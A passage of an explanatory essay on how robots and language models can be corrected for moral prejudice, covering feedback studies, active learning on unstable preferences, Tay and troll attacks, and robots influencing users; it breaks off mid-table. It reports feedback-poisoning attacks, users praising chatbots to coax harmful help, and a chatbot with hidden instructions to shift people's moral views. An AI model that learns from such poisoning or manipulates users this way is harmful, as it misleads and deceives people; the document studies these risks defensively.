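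In one case, GPT-5.2 was acting as an adviser on side jobs and answered an unrelated question, which it should have declined, about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. After feedback on its answer, it still answered the question and changed only which painting job it recommended. A robot given a moral correction could similarly change the details of its advice but keep the prejudice.

The content of the feedback mattered a great deal. On the specialist-knowledge tasks, models that tried again without feedback fixed 36.5% of the requirements they had failed. Models told only that they had failed did no better, fixing 34.4%, but those given feedback from a critic who knew the marking criteria fixed 73.8%. This is another reason to doubt the value of Alfie's "Do you agree?", because a "no" doesn't explain what was wrong. On coding tasks, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved considerably when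 told only that its program had failed, so some models can find certain errors themselves.

A model can also acknowledge a correction without fully acting on it. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash ambiguous requests and clarified them later in the conversation. Pro succeeded in 42.8% of these tasks, compared with 50.0% when the clear information came first. Its final answers sometimes kept traces of the original misunderstanding, especially in code. Telling the models to discard the old interpretation reduced these traces. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. As a simple precaution, a robot can still judge the question again from the beginning, with the correction included, instead of editing its old answer.

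The correction may also disappear when the conversation ends. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six AI systems to write messages that justified digital abuse, such as tracking a partner. The systems acknowledged the problem when the researchers criticised a harmful message, but in new conversations, between 96% and 100% of the prompts that had produced such messages did so again. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, but the result is unsurprising, because commercial models don't change their parameters in response to a conversation. A robot built on such a model could acknowledge a user's correction about nurses and still give another boy the same bad advice the next day.

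Storing notes about past conversations solves this problem but creates others. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that models couldn't use a later correction when their memory had kept a wrong conclusion but dropped the evidence for it. For example, the robot's notes might record that a boy is unsuited to nursing but omit that the only reason was his sex. If a user later says that nurses needn't be women, the robot can't tell that this affects its conclusion about him. It should therefore store each judgement with the reason for it.

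Bad notes can also be difficult to remove. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examined AI assistants that had saved users' claims in their notes. Telling an assistant to edit its notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. Two rounds of editing reduced later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one assistant and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another, but about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. A user who wants to undo a correction should be able to delete the entry themselves instead of asking the robot to forget it.

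The wording of a stored correction matters too. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports tests in which systems with memory prepared in advance repeated outdated facts on most items, even when they were given the correction. They were much more likely to adopt an update that named the question it answered. "Must a nurse be a woman? No" may therefore work better than a general remark about nurses, and the Revision Transformer already stores its corrections in this form. But the systems adopted false updates of this kind almost as readily as true ones, so wording that makes a robot easier to correct could also make it easier to mislead.

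## Whether active learning works on unstable and noisy moral answers

Active learning uses each answer to choose the next question, so a misleading answer can do more harm than it would under random questioning. Keswani and colleagues argued in 2024 that the usual methods rely on three assumptions about a person's moral preferences:

- The preferences stay the same over time, whatever order the questions come in.
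- The type of model that the learner uses can represent them.
- The answers contain little noise, or random variation.

Studies in which people decide who should get a kidney suggest that all three can fail.

### How often people change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of fictional kidney patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how many people depended on them and how long they had been waiting. There were ten daily sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. Across two studies, the researchers recruited 112 people and analysed the 71 who answered at least half of the questions.

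When nearly everyone agreed on a repeated pair, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On pairs that divided people, they departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time according to the paper's abstract, although the averages it lists for individual pairs run from 10% to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were consistent on every repeated pair.

These percentages understate how often two answers conflict, because they compare each answer with the person's most common one. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, a robot that asked them the same question twice would get two different answers about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

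Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation. In the second study, people had to confirm every choice, and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of the repeated cases. They also took longer when their answer differed from their usual one. People were least consistent when their own priorities gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests these were difficult decisions.

Boerstler and colleagues point out that unstable answers are a serious problem for learning someone's preferences, because people answer least reliably in the most informative cases. Uncertainty sampling and the boundary rule are designed to select these cases.

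The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of the pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. Some of the disagreement occurs because 60 answers aren't enough to fit a model precisely. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated people who always followed one strict rule, and found that their session models agreed on 89% of the pairs. The 9-point gap suggests that real people weighed the features differently from day to day, although models of a consistent person with a more complicated rule might also agree on less than 89%.

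*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger group of 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when a pair involved more trade-offs.

People's preferences also seemed to change in different ways. The 147 people whose answers and session models were both more stable mainly came to rely more on whichever feature they already cared about most. The 153 people who were less stable on both measures kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature. Models trained on one person's answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the less stable group. For that group, errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since training.

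A robot would need to know why someone's answers had changed. A person who starts to rely on a single feature may have worked out what matters to them, in which case the robot should follow the later answers. But they may just be tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and suggest asking people for their reasons.

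### How people reach their answers

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about their reasons. Two of the three pairs they discussed came from the earlier study, where many people had changed their answers.

While explaining their views, four people changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One first said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six people lacked confidence in some of their decisions. Talking through a decision may have caused some of these changes, and a robot that asks users for their reasons could have the same effect.

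The interviews also cast doubt on models that add up weighted features. Ten people used thresholds or other rules that don't fit such a model. One of them thought it mattered whether a patient had children, but not whether they had one or two. Others cared about a patient's children only if the patient or the children were young, so the importance of one feature depended on another. Many people still said that adding up weights was the best description of how they decided, though they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

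### Active and random questioning in simulations

Keswani and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true preferences, to find out how such behaviour affects active learning. Each simulated person had a weight between -1 and 1 for each of 3 to 15 features, and preferred whichever option had the higher weighted total. The researchers created 50 people for each setting and asked each one 5 to 50 questions. They chose the questions at random, by the boundary rule or by BALD, the Bayesian method. They then fitted a weighted-sum model to the answers and tested how often it predicted the person's choice on 1,000 new pairs.

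| What goes wrong | BALD compared with random questions | Boundary rule compared with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Better | Better |
| One change of mind, 5 features | Often recovers and does better | Recovers more slowly |
| One change of mind after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Often similar or worse | Often similar or worse |
| Random errors in the answers | Better | Better only if the errors are small |
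| Weights that vary from question to question | Similar, unless the variation is small | Similar, unless the variation is small |
| A model that can't represent the preferences | Similar, or slightly better | Similar, or slightly better |

The changes of mind ranged from modest to drastic. Some simulated people kept only the weight on their most important feature, some went from weighing one feature to weighing all of them, and some replaced every weight. With 5 features, when people switched early to a single feature, BALD overtook random questioning within about 10 further questions. It took up to 20 when they replaced every weight. With 10 features, neither active method did better than random questioning after such a drastic change. Both methods recovered well when people dropped all but their four most important features.

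To test the second assumption, the researchers simulated people whose preferences a weighted sum couldn't capture. Some used if-then rules, some gave one feature more weight depending on another, and some considered features the learner couldn't observe. Active learning still helped if only a few features interacted or were missing. The advantage shrank as the mismatch grew, because the methods chose questions to improve a model that could never fit the answers well. With if-then rules and few features, both methods performed about the same as random questioning or worse.

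The effect of noise depended on where it entered. In one simulation, the simulated person worked out the difference between the two options correctly, but a random error then affected their answer. BALD handled this well and could do better than random questioning after as few as 20 questions. In the other simulation, the person's weights varied around an average each time they answered, and neither active method had an advantage unless the variation was small.

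Part of this contrast may come from the amount of noise rather than its source. The features ran from 1 to 10, and any error in a weight is multiplied by the difference between the two options on that feature. If the features are spread evenly over this range, the same noise setting disturbs a comparison roughly four times as much when applied to the weights as when applied to the answer. A fairer test would set both kinds of noise to reverse the same number of answers.

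Even so, the second kind of noise matters because the kidney studies suggest that people's weights vary. But the simulation may be harsher than reality, since it drew new weights for every question, while the studies found differences between sessions.

### Why an early answer can mislead for so long

An early mistake affects both the robot's estimate and its choice of later questions. On the 0 to 100 scale of harmfulness from the earlier example, suppose a user's considered view is that actions up to 60 are acceptable. The robot knows only that the user accepts an action at 20 and rejects one at 80, so it asks about 50. The user hasn't thought about such cases before and rejects the action.

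The robot now places the boundary between 20 and 50. It asks about 35, then 42.5, then 46.25 and so on, and the user correctly accepts each one. After five answers, the robot puts the boundary at 49.5, more than 10 points too low. All five answers fit this wrong estimate, because only a question between 50 and 60 could have revealed the mistake, and the robot has stopped asking about that range.

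If the robot had instead chosen actions at random from the whole scale, one question in ten would have fallen between 50 and 60. Twenty random questions would have included at least one in that range about 88% of the time. The user would have accepted that action, showing the robot that one of the answers was wrong.

A method that allows for mistakes can also recover from them. Suppose the robot starts with the boundary equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 80, and assumes that one answer in ten is wrong. After the user rejects the action at 50, the robot estimates a 10% chance that the boundary is above 50. When the user then accepts the actions at 35, 42.5 and 46.25, this probability rises to 17%, then 28%, then 44%. Repeated acceptances just below 50 suggest that the first answer may have been wrong, so the robot will soon ask about an action above 50. This probably helps explain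 why BALD recovered better than the boundary rule in the simulations. With 10 features instead of one, the estimate can be wrong in many more ways, so finding the mistake takes longer.

A real change of mind does more damage to active learning than a single mistaken answer. If someone changes their view after 30 questions, the robot has 30 answers that describe the old view and support one another. Active learning also uses these outdated answers to choose the next question, whereas random questioning doesn't.

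Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring a user's first few answers or giving older answers less weight. Either would help with a user whose views settle with practice, but would be wrong for a user whose later answers are worse because of tiredness. If the robot ignored the first twenty answers, it would also lose ten days of data from a household that answers two questions a day.

A robot could also repeat important questions on different days. If a user gives their considered answer 86% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time. This triples the number of questions, so a robot should probably reserve it for judgements that affect many others. If the answers keep changing, the user may not have a settled view, and taking the majority would hide this.

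### Letting people say that they can't decide

Some unstable answers may come from people who can't decide but have to choose anyway. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) tested what happens when a learner treats these forced choices as real preferences. They simulated 40 people with five priorities each and used BALD to choose the questions. When the simulated people couldn't decide, they tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured the person most like themselves.

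The learned models usually made good decisions, but occasionally made very bad ones. On average, they lost 0.5% to 2.6% of the difference in value between the best and worst options, and in the worst cases they lost 17% to 39%. Both losses were largest when undecided people favoured someone like themselves. The learner treated this habit as a moral priority, and in 35 of the 40 runs its weights shifted towards the person's own characteristics. The simulation assumed this habit, so it doesn't show that people have it, but if they do, forcing them to choose could give a robot a new prejudice.

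Letting people say "I can't decide" made learning much faster. At a moderate level of indecision, the total error in the learned weights (maximum 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced choices, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the learner had an exact model of how people made those choices. When the learner discarded the undecided answers, the error was 0.34.

Undecided answers are useful because they show the robot that neither option has a clear advantage, whereas a preference shows only which option has the higher score, not by how much. Having people also explain whether they were torn between strong reasons or didn't care either way made almost no difference, so a single "I can't decide" answer would probably be enough.

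These gains depend on people reporting their indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the option to report indecision because deciding takes effort. Real users would probably benefit less than simulated ones, but the option is easy to add, and "it depends" is already a natural answer to many moral questions.

### Tests with real answers

Keswani and colleagues called for experiments in which people answer both randomly and actively chosen questions. The later kidney studies measure how people's answers vary, but don't use active learning to choose the questions. Johnston and colleagues had already used an active method in 2023 to ask people online how to prioritise COVID-19 patients, so such experiments are at least practical.

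A result from outside ethics is discouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests several methods for learning a reward function from comparisons between two recorded attempts at a task. The main experiments used artificial answers that always favoured the attempt with the higher reward. In a further test with real people's answers, no method did better with active questioning than with random questioning. Those answers came from several people, so disagreement between them may explain part of the result. No method predicted the answers well, so the test may also have been too hard to show a difference.

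### What carries over to a robot with a prejudice

The goal in the kidney studies and the simulations is to learn how one person weighs different considerations. Unstable answers may be less of a problem when the goal is to correct a prejudice. People were about 99% consistent on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. A user who thinks that men can be nurses will probably still think so tomorrow, so a single answer may be enough to correct a robot that disagrees. Instability matters more for contested judgements, such as whether a robot should give priority to disadvantaged people in a rescue.

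The problem of using the wrong type of model applies more directly here. Suppose a user thinks that a person's sex shouldn't matter when the robot recommends a job, but should matter when a patient asks for a nurse of the same sex to wash them. A model with one fixed weight for sex can't represent both views. If the user corrects the job recommendation, the robot may start ignoring the patient's request. If the user then corrects that, the robot may return to its old job advice. The robot's developers could then wrongly conclude that the user keeps changing their mind.

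Active learning may also work less well with more features. In the simulations, it already had trouble with major changes of mind at 10 features, while the sentence embeddings in the Moral Choice Machine contain 512 numbers. The comparison is rough, because a robot might need only a few combinations of those numbers to represent a user's views. But results with 5 features may not apply to the robot's own model, which is a good reason to test any selection rule on that model.

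Tests of bias correction also need to report results separately for each group, because overall accuracy can hide errors about a small minority. Keswani and colleagues scored their methods by the share of new choices that the model predicted correctly. If 2% of a robot's judgements concern a small minority, the robot could get all of them wrong and still score 98%. Similarly, average losses in Flanigan and Si's simulations were small, but the worst ones were large.

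Some kinds of unfairness can't be found by comparing individual cases. Flanigan and Si prove that answers about one decision at a time can't reveal certain priorities about how a whole set of decisions turns out. Suppose a careers robot has one nursing place to fill each week and asks a user whether it should go to a woman or an equally suitable man. The user might reasonably say every time that either would be fine, but still object if all fifty places in a year went to women. To learn this, the robot would have to describe the overall pattern of its recommendations and ask the user whether it was fair.

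## When users disagree or mislead the robot

A robot that learns from many people has to decide whose corrections to accept. *Alfie* opens with the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist and sexually inappropriate messages after talking to Twitter users. Alfie's developers built their robot partly to avoid a repeat of this failure.

### What went wrong with Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 to learn how people talk by talking to them. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes the first few hours as harmless banter and weak jokes. Then someone on the message board 4chan shared a link to the account and encouraged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Within 16 hours Tay had posted more than 95,000 times, and Microsoft suspended it.

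Much of the abuse involved no learning. Tay had a function that repeated whatever a user told it to, and a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, traces many of the worst posts to copying. Microsoft could have prevented those by removing the function. But Tay also wrote some offensive posts without being told to repeat them. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum attributes such replies to language Tay had picked up from the trolls. It's hard to be sure of this for any single post, because Microsoft had also trained Tay on public data, which may have contained similar language.

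Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested its chatbot Tay before the release, and it blamed attackers who had coordinated to exploit a vulnerability. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, reply that all software that learns from the public has this vulnerability, so its developers should expect such attacks. Tay could not assess the credibility of the people teaching it. Miller and colleagues add that staff should have checked its posts before the public saw them. The attackers would then not have known whether they were succeeding, and would have had no audience.

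Miller and colleagues prefer software that is "boringly predictable", and doubt that human-like adaptability is worth the risk. That would rule out most of what Alfie's developers had in mind. But a robot that never learns from its users keeps whatever prejudices it absorbed from text. Microsoft designed its next chatbot, Zo, to shut down conversations about contentious topics such as politics and religion, but a robot that answers moral questions can't easily avoid such topics.

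*Alfie* treats Tay as a warning about unattended AI models, but it was Tay's learning from users that went unattended. Users who can correct a robot's prejudices can also teach it new ones, and the paper describes no check on who is answering. It also suggests that the robot could be retrained during a conversation. Retraining it later on the stored disagreements is much safer, because someone can review the corrections before they change the robot's judgements.

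### Three users, one correction

Suppose a user asks, "Is it okay to give my Romani neighbour a spare key?" The robot says yes and asks whether the user agrees. Three people might each answer no:

- Ines thinks nobody should give neighbours a key.
- Paul sincerely believes the stereotype that Romani people steal.
- Max doesn't believe it, but wants the robot to say something racist to the next visitor.

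The robot stores the same question and the same "no" in each case, even though Ines disagrees with it about keys, Paul shares a prejudice with much of the text that robots learn from, and Max is lying.

It would help to ask a paired question about a neighbour without mentioning any background. Ines will say no again, while Paul and Max will probably say yes. The robot can then keep her correction and apply it to neighbours in general. Telling Paul from Max is harder. If the robot asks for a reason, Paul will give his, but Max can give the same one, or claim to share Ines's view and answer both questions as she would.

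The robot should reject both men's corrections here, so it doesn't need to know which of them is lying. But knowing would help it weigh their other answers, because Paul's opinion on whether to wake a sleeping guest is probably as good as anyone's, whereas everything Max says is suspect. To tell the two apart, the robot would need a long record of each user's answers, and a museum visitor might give only two or three.

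Honest corrections can also be too personal to apply to everyone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. They used a language model to sort feedback from real chatbot conversations, and it classified 47.9% of the cases as feedback that should affect the answers to other people with the same question. A human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. Most people don't ask chatbots about morals, so the share for moral corrections may be quite different. It could easily be lower, since a correction about meat or religion often expresses the user's own values.

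### Combining a hundred answers

Imagine that 100 households own robots from the same company. The robots say that it's fine to hire a Romani cleaner, and the company asks every household whether it agrees. Seventy say no because they believe the stereotype about theft. Thirty say yes, including all five Romani households. The effect on Romani cleaners depends on how the company combines the answers:

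| Method | Households whose robot now advises against hiring |
|---|---|
| Ignore the corrections | 0 |
| Majority vote | 100 |
| Weight users by their agreement with others | 100 |
| One profile for Romani households, one for the rest | 95 |
| A separate profile for each household | 70 |
| Report the disagreement | 0, but every user hears that most people object |

Majority voting works well when people make independent mistakes and are usually right, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. When most people share a prejudice, asking more of them makes the robot more likely to get the wrong answer. If 70% of a large population holds the prejudice, one randomly chosen user will give the prejudiced answer 70% of the time, and most of a random group of eleven will give it 92% of the time.

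Weighting users by reliability is meant to reduce the influence of careless or dishonest people. The company rarely knows the right answers, so it might estimate reliability from how often a user agrees with the majority. Suppose it has asked 20 questions. Everyone agreed on 15, and the other five were about Romani people and split the households the same way, 70 to 30. The seventy agreed with the majority every time and get a weight of 1, while the thirty agreed 15 times out of 20 and get 0.75. Weighting raises the vote against hiring from 70% to 76%. If the company excludes everyone below 80% agreement, it removes all thirty, including every Romani household, and the vote becomes unanimous.

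The company could instead test users on questions whose answers it is sure of. All 100 households will pass questions about murder, so those will change nothing. The seventy will fail questions about stereotypes of Romani people, and the result will flip once their weight falls below 0.43 of everyone else's. But the company can write those questions only if it has already decided that the stereotype is wrong, and then it doesn't need users to vote on the cleaner.

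Separate profiles confine each correction to the household that made it. If the households follow their robots' advice, a cleaner who applies to all of them will still be turned down by 70. Profiles for whole groups are worse in this example, because the 25 other households that had no objection share a profile with the 70 and are outvoted. The Romani households' robots give fair advice, but those households would not have turned the cleaner down anyway.

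The company could also have the robot explain that people are divided and why. This keeps the company's engineers aware that all five households from the affected group rejected the stereotype, which the other methods can hide. The drawback is that the robot makes a prejudice sound like a respectable position, and some users may find a majority of 70 out of 100 persuasive. The method also fails when the robot has to act, such as when it ranks applicants for a cleaning job and must put someone first.

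The cleaner gets the best result if the company ignores the corrections, but the company couldn't work that out by counting votes. It needs a rule that doesn't depend on the vote, such as never counting a person's ethnicity against them. A majority vote would work well for a question on which people make honest, independent mistakes, so the company shouldn't use one method for everything.

### Finding unhelpful users automatically

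Malicious users should be easier to handle than prejudiced ones because they tend to misbehave repeatedly. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on a program that learns to tell safe messages from offensive ones. The program learned from 200 messages, about ten from each simulated user. Honest users labelled their messages correctly, while ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

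With only honest users, the program's error rate was 4%. When half the users were trolls, it rose to 31%. The most successful filter against these trolls worked as follows:

1. Divide all the answers into several parts. Hold one part back, train a model on the others and have it predict the answers in the missing part. Repeat this for every part.
2. Compare each user's answers with the predictions, and discard everything from users who disagree too often.
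3. From the remaining users, discard the individual answers that disagree.
4. Train the final program on what is left.

The researchers also tested filters that use just one of these two kinds of removal, and a harder type of troll who supplies only subtly offensive messages and marks them all as safe.

| What the filter removes | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with subtle trolls |
|---|---|---|
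| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious answers | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious answers | 12% | 28% |
| Every troll's answers, with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record clearly helped against ordinary trolls, as long as the filter also judged single answers. Against the subtle trolls, all three filters made the results worse, and none of the other methods the researchers tried improved them. The model probably couldn't recognise the messages as offensive, so its predictions matched the trolls' labels. A moral robot could have the same trouble with politely expressed prejudice.

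Filtering also has a downside for honest users. In the ordinary-troll test, only 54% of the answers that the best filter removed were ones it was meant to catch. When there were no trolls, the filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5%. That increase is a reasonable trade-off for a company that expects trolls, but a household robot may never encounter any and so may not benefit from filtering.

The more serious problem is that this filter measures a user's honesty by how well their answers agree with a model trained on everyone's answers. In the main test, half the users were trolls who were wrong 80% of the time, so about 60% of all the labels were still right. In the cleaner example, however, 70% of the answers are prejudiced, so the model would learn the stereotype, and the thirty households that reject it would look like trolls. Ju and colleagues didn't test sincere disagreement, and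 nothing in their method would protect it.

They tested the idea on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. Paid raters judged 31% of the human messages in the sample to be of poor quality, and called 42% of those rude or inappropriate. Considering a user's other messages again made the poor ones easier to find. This is evidence that troublesome users are common and consistent, although the task was to spot poor messages, not false corrections.

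### What newer studies add

Users can mislead a robot by agreeing with it as well as by disagreeing. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two large collections of chatbot conversations and found that requests that led users to praise the chatbot were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read the conversations, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests, and that some of the praise was meant to encourage it to help with harmful tasks. A robot that treats every "yes, I agree" as evidence of good judgement will learn from this kind of praise too.

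A few users may be enough to do damage. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) report that a single ordinary user's ratings could change a feedback-trained model's answers to everyone, and they call for stronger defences.

One defence is to have a capable language model read each correction and reject the bad ones, but the results of Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that this would also reject some of the most valuable ones. They asked models to improve faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. The feedback therefore helped both models, at least after the researchers had removed complaints that were too personal to apply to everyone.

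They then took the cases in which only the answer written with feedback had solved the problem, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two answers. It chose the one that solved the problem in just 34% of the cases from Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of those from Qwen3-8B. These numbers are uncertain, because the automatic check of whether an answer had solved a real user's problem agreed only weakly with human checkers. The check was much more reliable on errors that the researchers had planted. On those, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right answer 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen3-8B, so it still missed many good corrections.

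In a further test with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the model was right 88% of the time on problems it could have solved without feedback, and 72% on problems it could solve only with feedback. Models seem to be worse at recognising a good correction when they couldn't have made it themselves. A robot's confident errors are judgements that its model would not correct on its own. If the model holds a stereotype about Romani people, it may well dismiss a user who objects to the stereotype and accept one who repeats it.

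A company could use such a model to sort corrections rather than to accept or reject them. A human reviewer would get the corrections that change how the robot treats a group of people, and those where the model's judgement differs sharply from the user's. Ju and colleagues mention another option, letting trusted users settle disputes, much as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism. Either option would be slow, but few moral corrections are urgent.

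### Personal or shared moral settings

If users can't agree, each could have a robot that follows their own values. Friedrich and colleagues, who built the correction memory described earlier, make the best case for this. Moral values vary between people as well as between cultures, so a model trained on one set of moral answers will probably never satisfy a whole population. Values also change over time, and most users can't afford to retrain a large model when theirs do. With a separate memory, users can start with it empty and add only the corrections they want. The researchers simulated the feedback, so it isn't known whether people would bother to do this.

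Personal settings also limit the damage from false feedback. If Tay had kept a separate memory for each user, the abuse that trolls taught it would mostly have been directed back at them. Ines could also have her rule about keys without imposing it on anyone else, and the robot wouldn't have to take sides between people who eat meat and people who don't.

The case against is that a robot's judgements often affect someone other than its owner. Ng and Kasneci, who audited language models on whom a robot should help first, warn that a misjudged priority, repeated across many robots, can lead to unequal access to help, and that following common preferences about age and status risks sidelining minorities. They want robots to respect cultural differences, but also want limits based on people's rights. They write about countries, but their argument applies at least as strongly to individual owners.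 Paul would rather not hire a Romani cleaner, but that gives him no right to a robot that helps him discriminate against the cleaner, who has no say in its settings.

A personal setting might also entrench Paul's own prejudice. The robot disagreed with him about his neighbour before he corrected it. Now, whenever he asks a similar question, it retrieves his own opinion and repeats it in a confident voice, which he may take as independent support. This effect is plausible, but no published study seems to have measured it for a robot's moral judgements.

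A sensible compromise is to allow personal settings only where the user bears the consequences. Users could decide what the robot says about their own diet, prayers or marriage, while shared rules would govern advice about hiring, renting and whom to help. A father could not teach the household robot to steer his daughter away from plumbing, even if he regards that as part of her upbringing. Some parents would call this interference by a technology company. Their objection has some merit, since the company's staff have prejudices too, but the daughter has more at stake than her father or the company.

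The rule still depends on who counts as bearing the consequences. Someone who eats meat sees dinner as a private matter, but someone who thinks killing animals is wrong would put it under the shared rules, because they believe eating meat harms others just as refusing to hire the cleaner does.

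## What user correction cannot be relied on to prevent

Rules for weighing corrections matter only once a user has made one. For a correction to stop a bad judgement from causing harm, several things have to go right. Take the careers robot that recommends plumbing to young men but not to young women, and suppose it gives this biased advice to 100 young women. The shares in this table are invented, and each applies only to the cases left by the row above:

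| What has to happen | Illustrative share | Cases left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices the faulty judgement | 50% | 50 |
| She disagrees with it | 70% | 35 |
| She tells the robot | 40% | 14 |
| Her correction is right | 80% | 11 |
| It comes before the harm | 50% | 6 |

Correction would prevent the harm in about 6 cases out of 100 (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.056). Even if each step worked 90% of the time, correction would still miss about 41 cases. To prevent 95, each step would need to work about 99% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the robot acts on every right correction, which none of the current methods guarantees.

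If users don't notice the bias, the other steps in correcting it can't help. Each young woman hears only the robot's advice to her, so a suggestion that she try hairdressing sounds harmless unless she knows what it told her brother. If half the users never notice the bias, correction can't prevent more than half the harm, however willing the rest are to speak up.

### Users who come round to the robot's view

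People who watched Pepper ask which computer to knock over came to see knocking one over as more acceptable, although Pepper never argued for it. A robot that states a moral opinion could have more influence, and a user who adopts the opinion won't correct it.

In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people give way to robots that disagree with them. Each of the 17 participants, who were students and researchers at Ghent University, sat between two Furhat heads, the type of robot Alfie runs on. In each of 21 rounds, the participant looked at pictures meant to represent a human value and chose which of two words described them better. Both robots then gave their own answers aloud, and the participant could keep the first choice or change it.

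The researchers designed one robot to seem aware of human values. In a separate task, it described a picture of a parent and child by saying how wonderful it is to have someone to take care of you, while the other robot praised the pastel colours. Fourteen participants could tell which robot was which, and they rated the value-aware one as more loyal, but they weren't reliably more likely to follow it. They changed their answer in 2.8% of rounds when only the value-aware robot disagreed with them and in 1.0% when only the other one did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When both robots disagreed with them, they changed their answer in 22.7% of rounds, about 15 of 66.

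The low figures for a single robot are less reassuring because the other robot agreed with the participant in those rounds, whereas a user at home would have to disagree with a robot without support. On the other hand, the researchers had picked pictures that both words fitted about equally well, so participants had little reason to keep their answers, and people would probably defend a moral conviction more firmly than a caption.

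Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested a much more serious decision, made after a much longer acquaintance with the adviser. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked with an adviser as part of a course. The adviser was a Furhat robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose how the deaths in an imaginary war would be divided between soldiers and civilians. The scale ran from 1 (all the soldiers die and all the civilians live, about six million deaths) to 5 (the reverse, about four million deaths). They chose first without advice, then after their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and again after their adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths.

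After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. The median answer moved from 2 to 3, towards the advice. Of the 30 who had changed, 28 changed again after the opposite recommendation, and 16 returned to their original answer. Tossell and colleagues found no significant difference between robot and human advisers, but with only 21 people in the human-adviser group, they could have missed a modest one.

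These numbers may overstate the advisers' influence, because no group answered three times without advice. Every cadet also received the two recommendations in the same order, so the strong return towards protecting civilians may reflect what the cadets believed all along as well as the second recommendation. Even so, about half of them changed their judgement on a matter of life and death, and a user who has just shifted towards a robot's view has less reason to correct it.

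More users might feel able to disagree with a robot's moral judgement if the robot also gave the best argument against it, and Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values together. This will work badly when the robot is confidently wrong, though, because its model may not produce a good argument against the error.

Distrust of machines might protect users. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) had people read about an assistant advising a repairman on whether to divert a runaway train, killing one miner to save four. Participants placed less moral trust in a robot assistant than in a human one (3.7 versus 4.5 out of 7) and blamed it more. The researchers excluded the 39% of the robot group who thought blaming a robot made no sense, so the results describe only people who take robots fairly seriously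 as advisers.

Starr and colleagues asked people to judge the advice but not to decide whether to follow it, and people's judgement of advice may not match whether they follow it. One cadet with a robot adviser wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," but the cadets in that group changed their answers about as often as those with a human adviser.

The influence can also outlast the conversation. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager's promotion of a relative who performed poorly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept off morals. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above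 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. These are the average ratings of the people who returned two weeks later:

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
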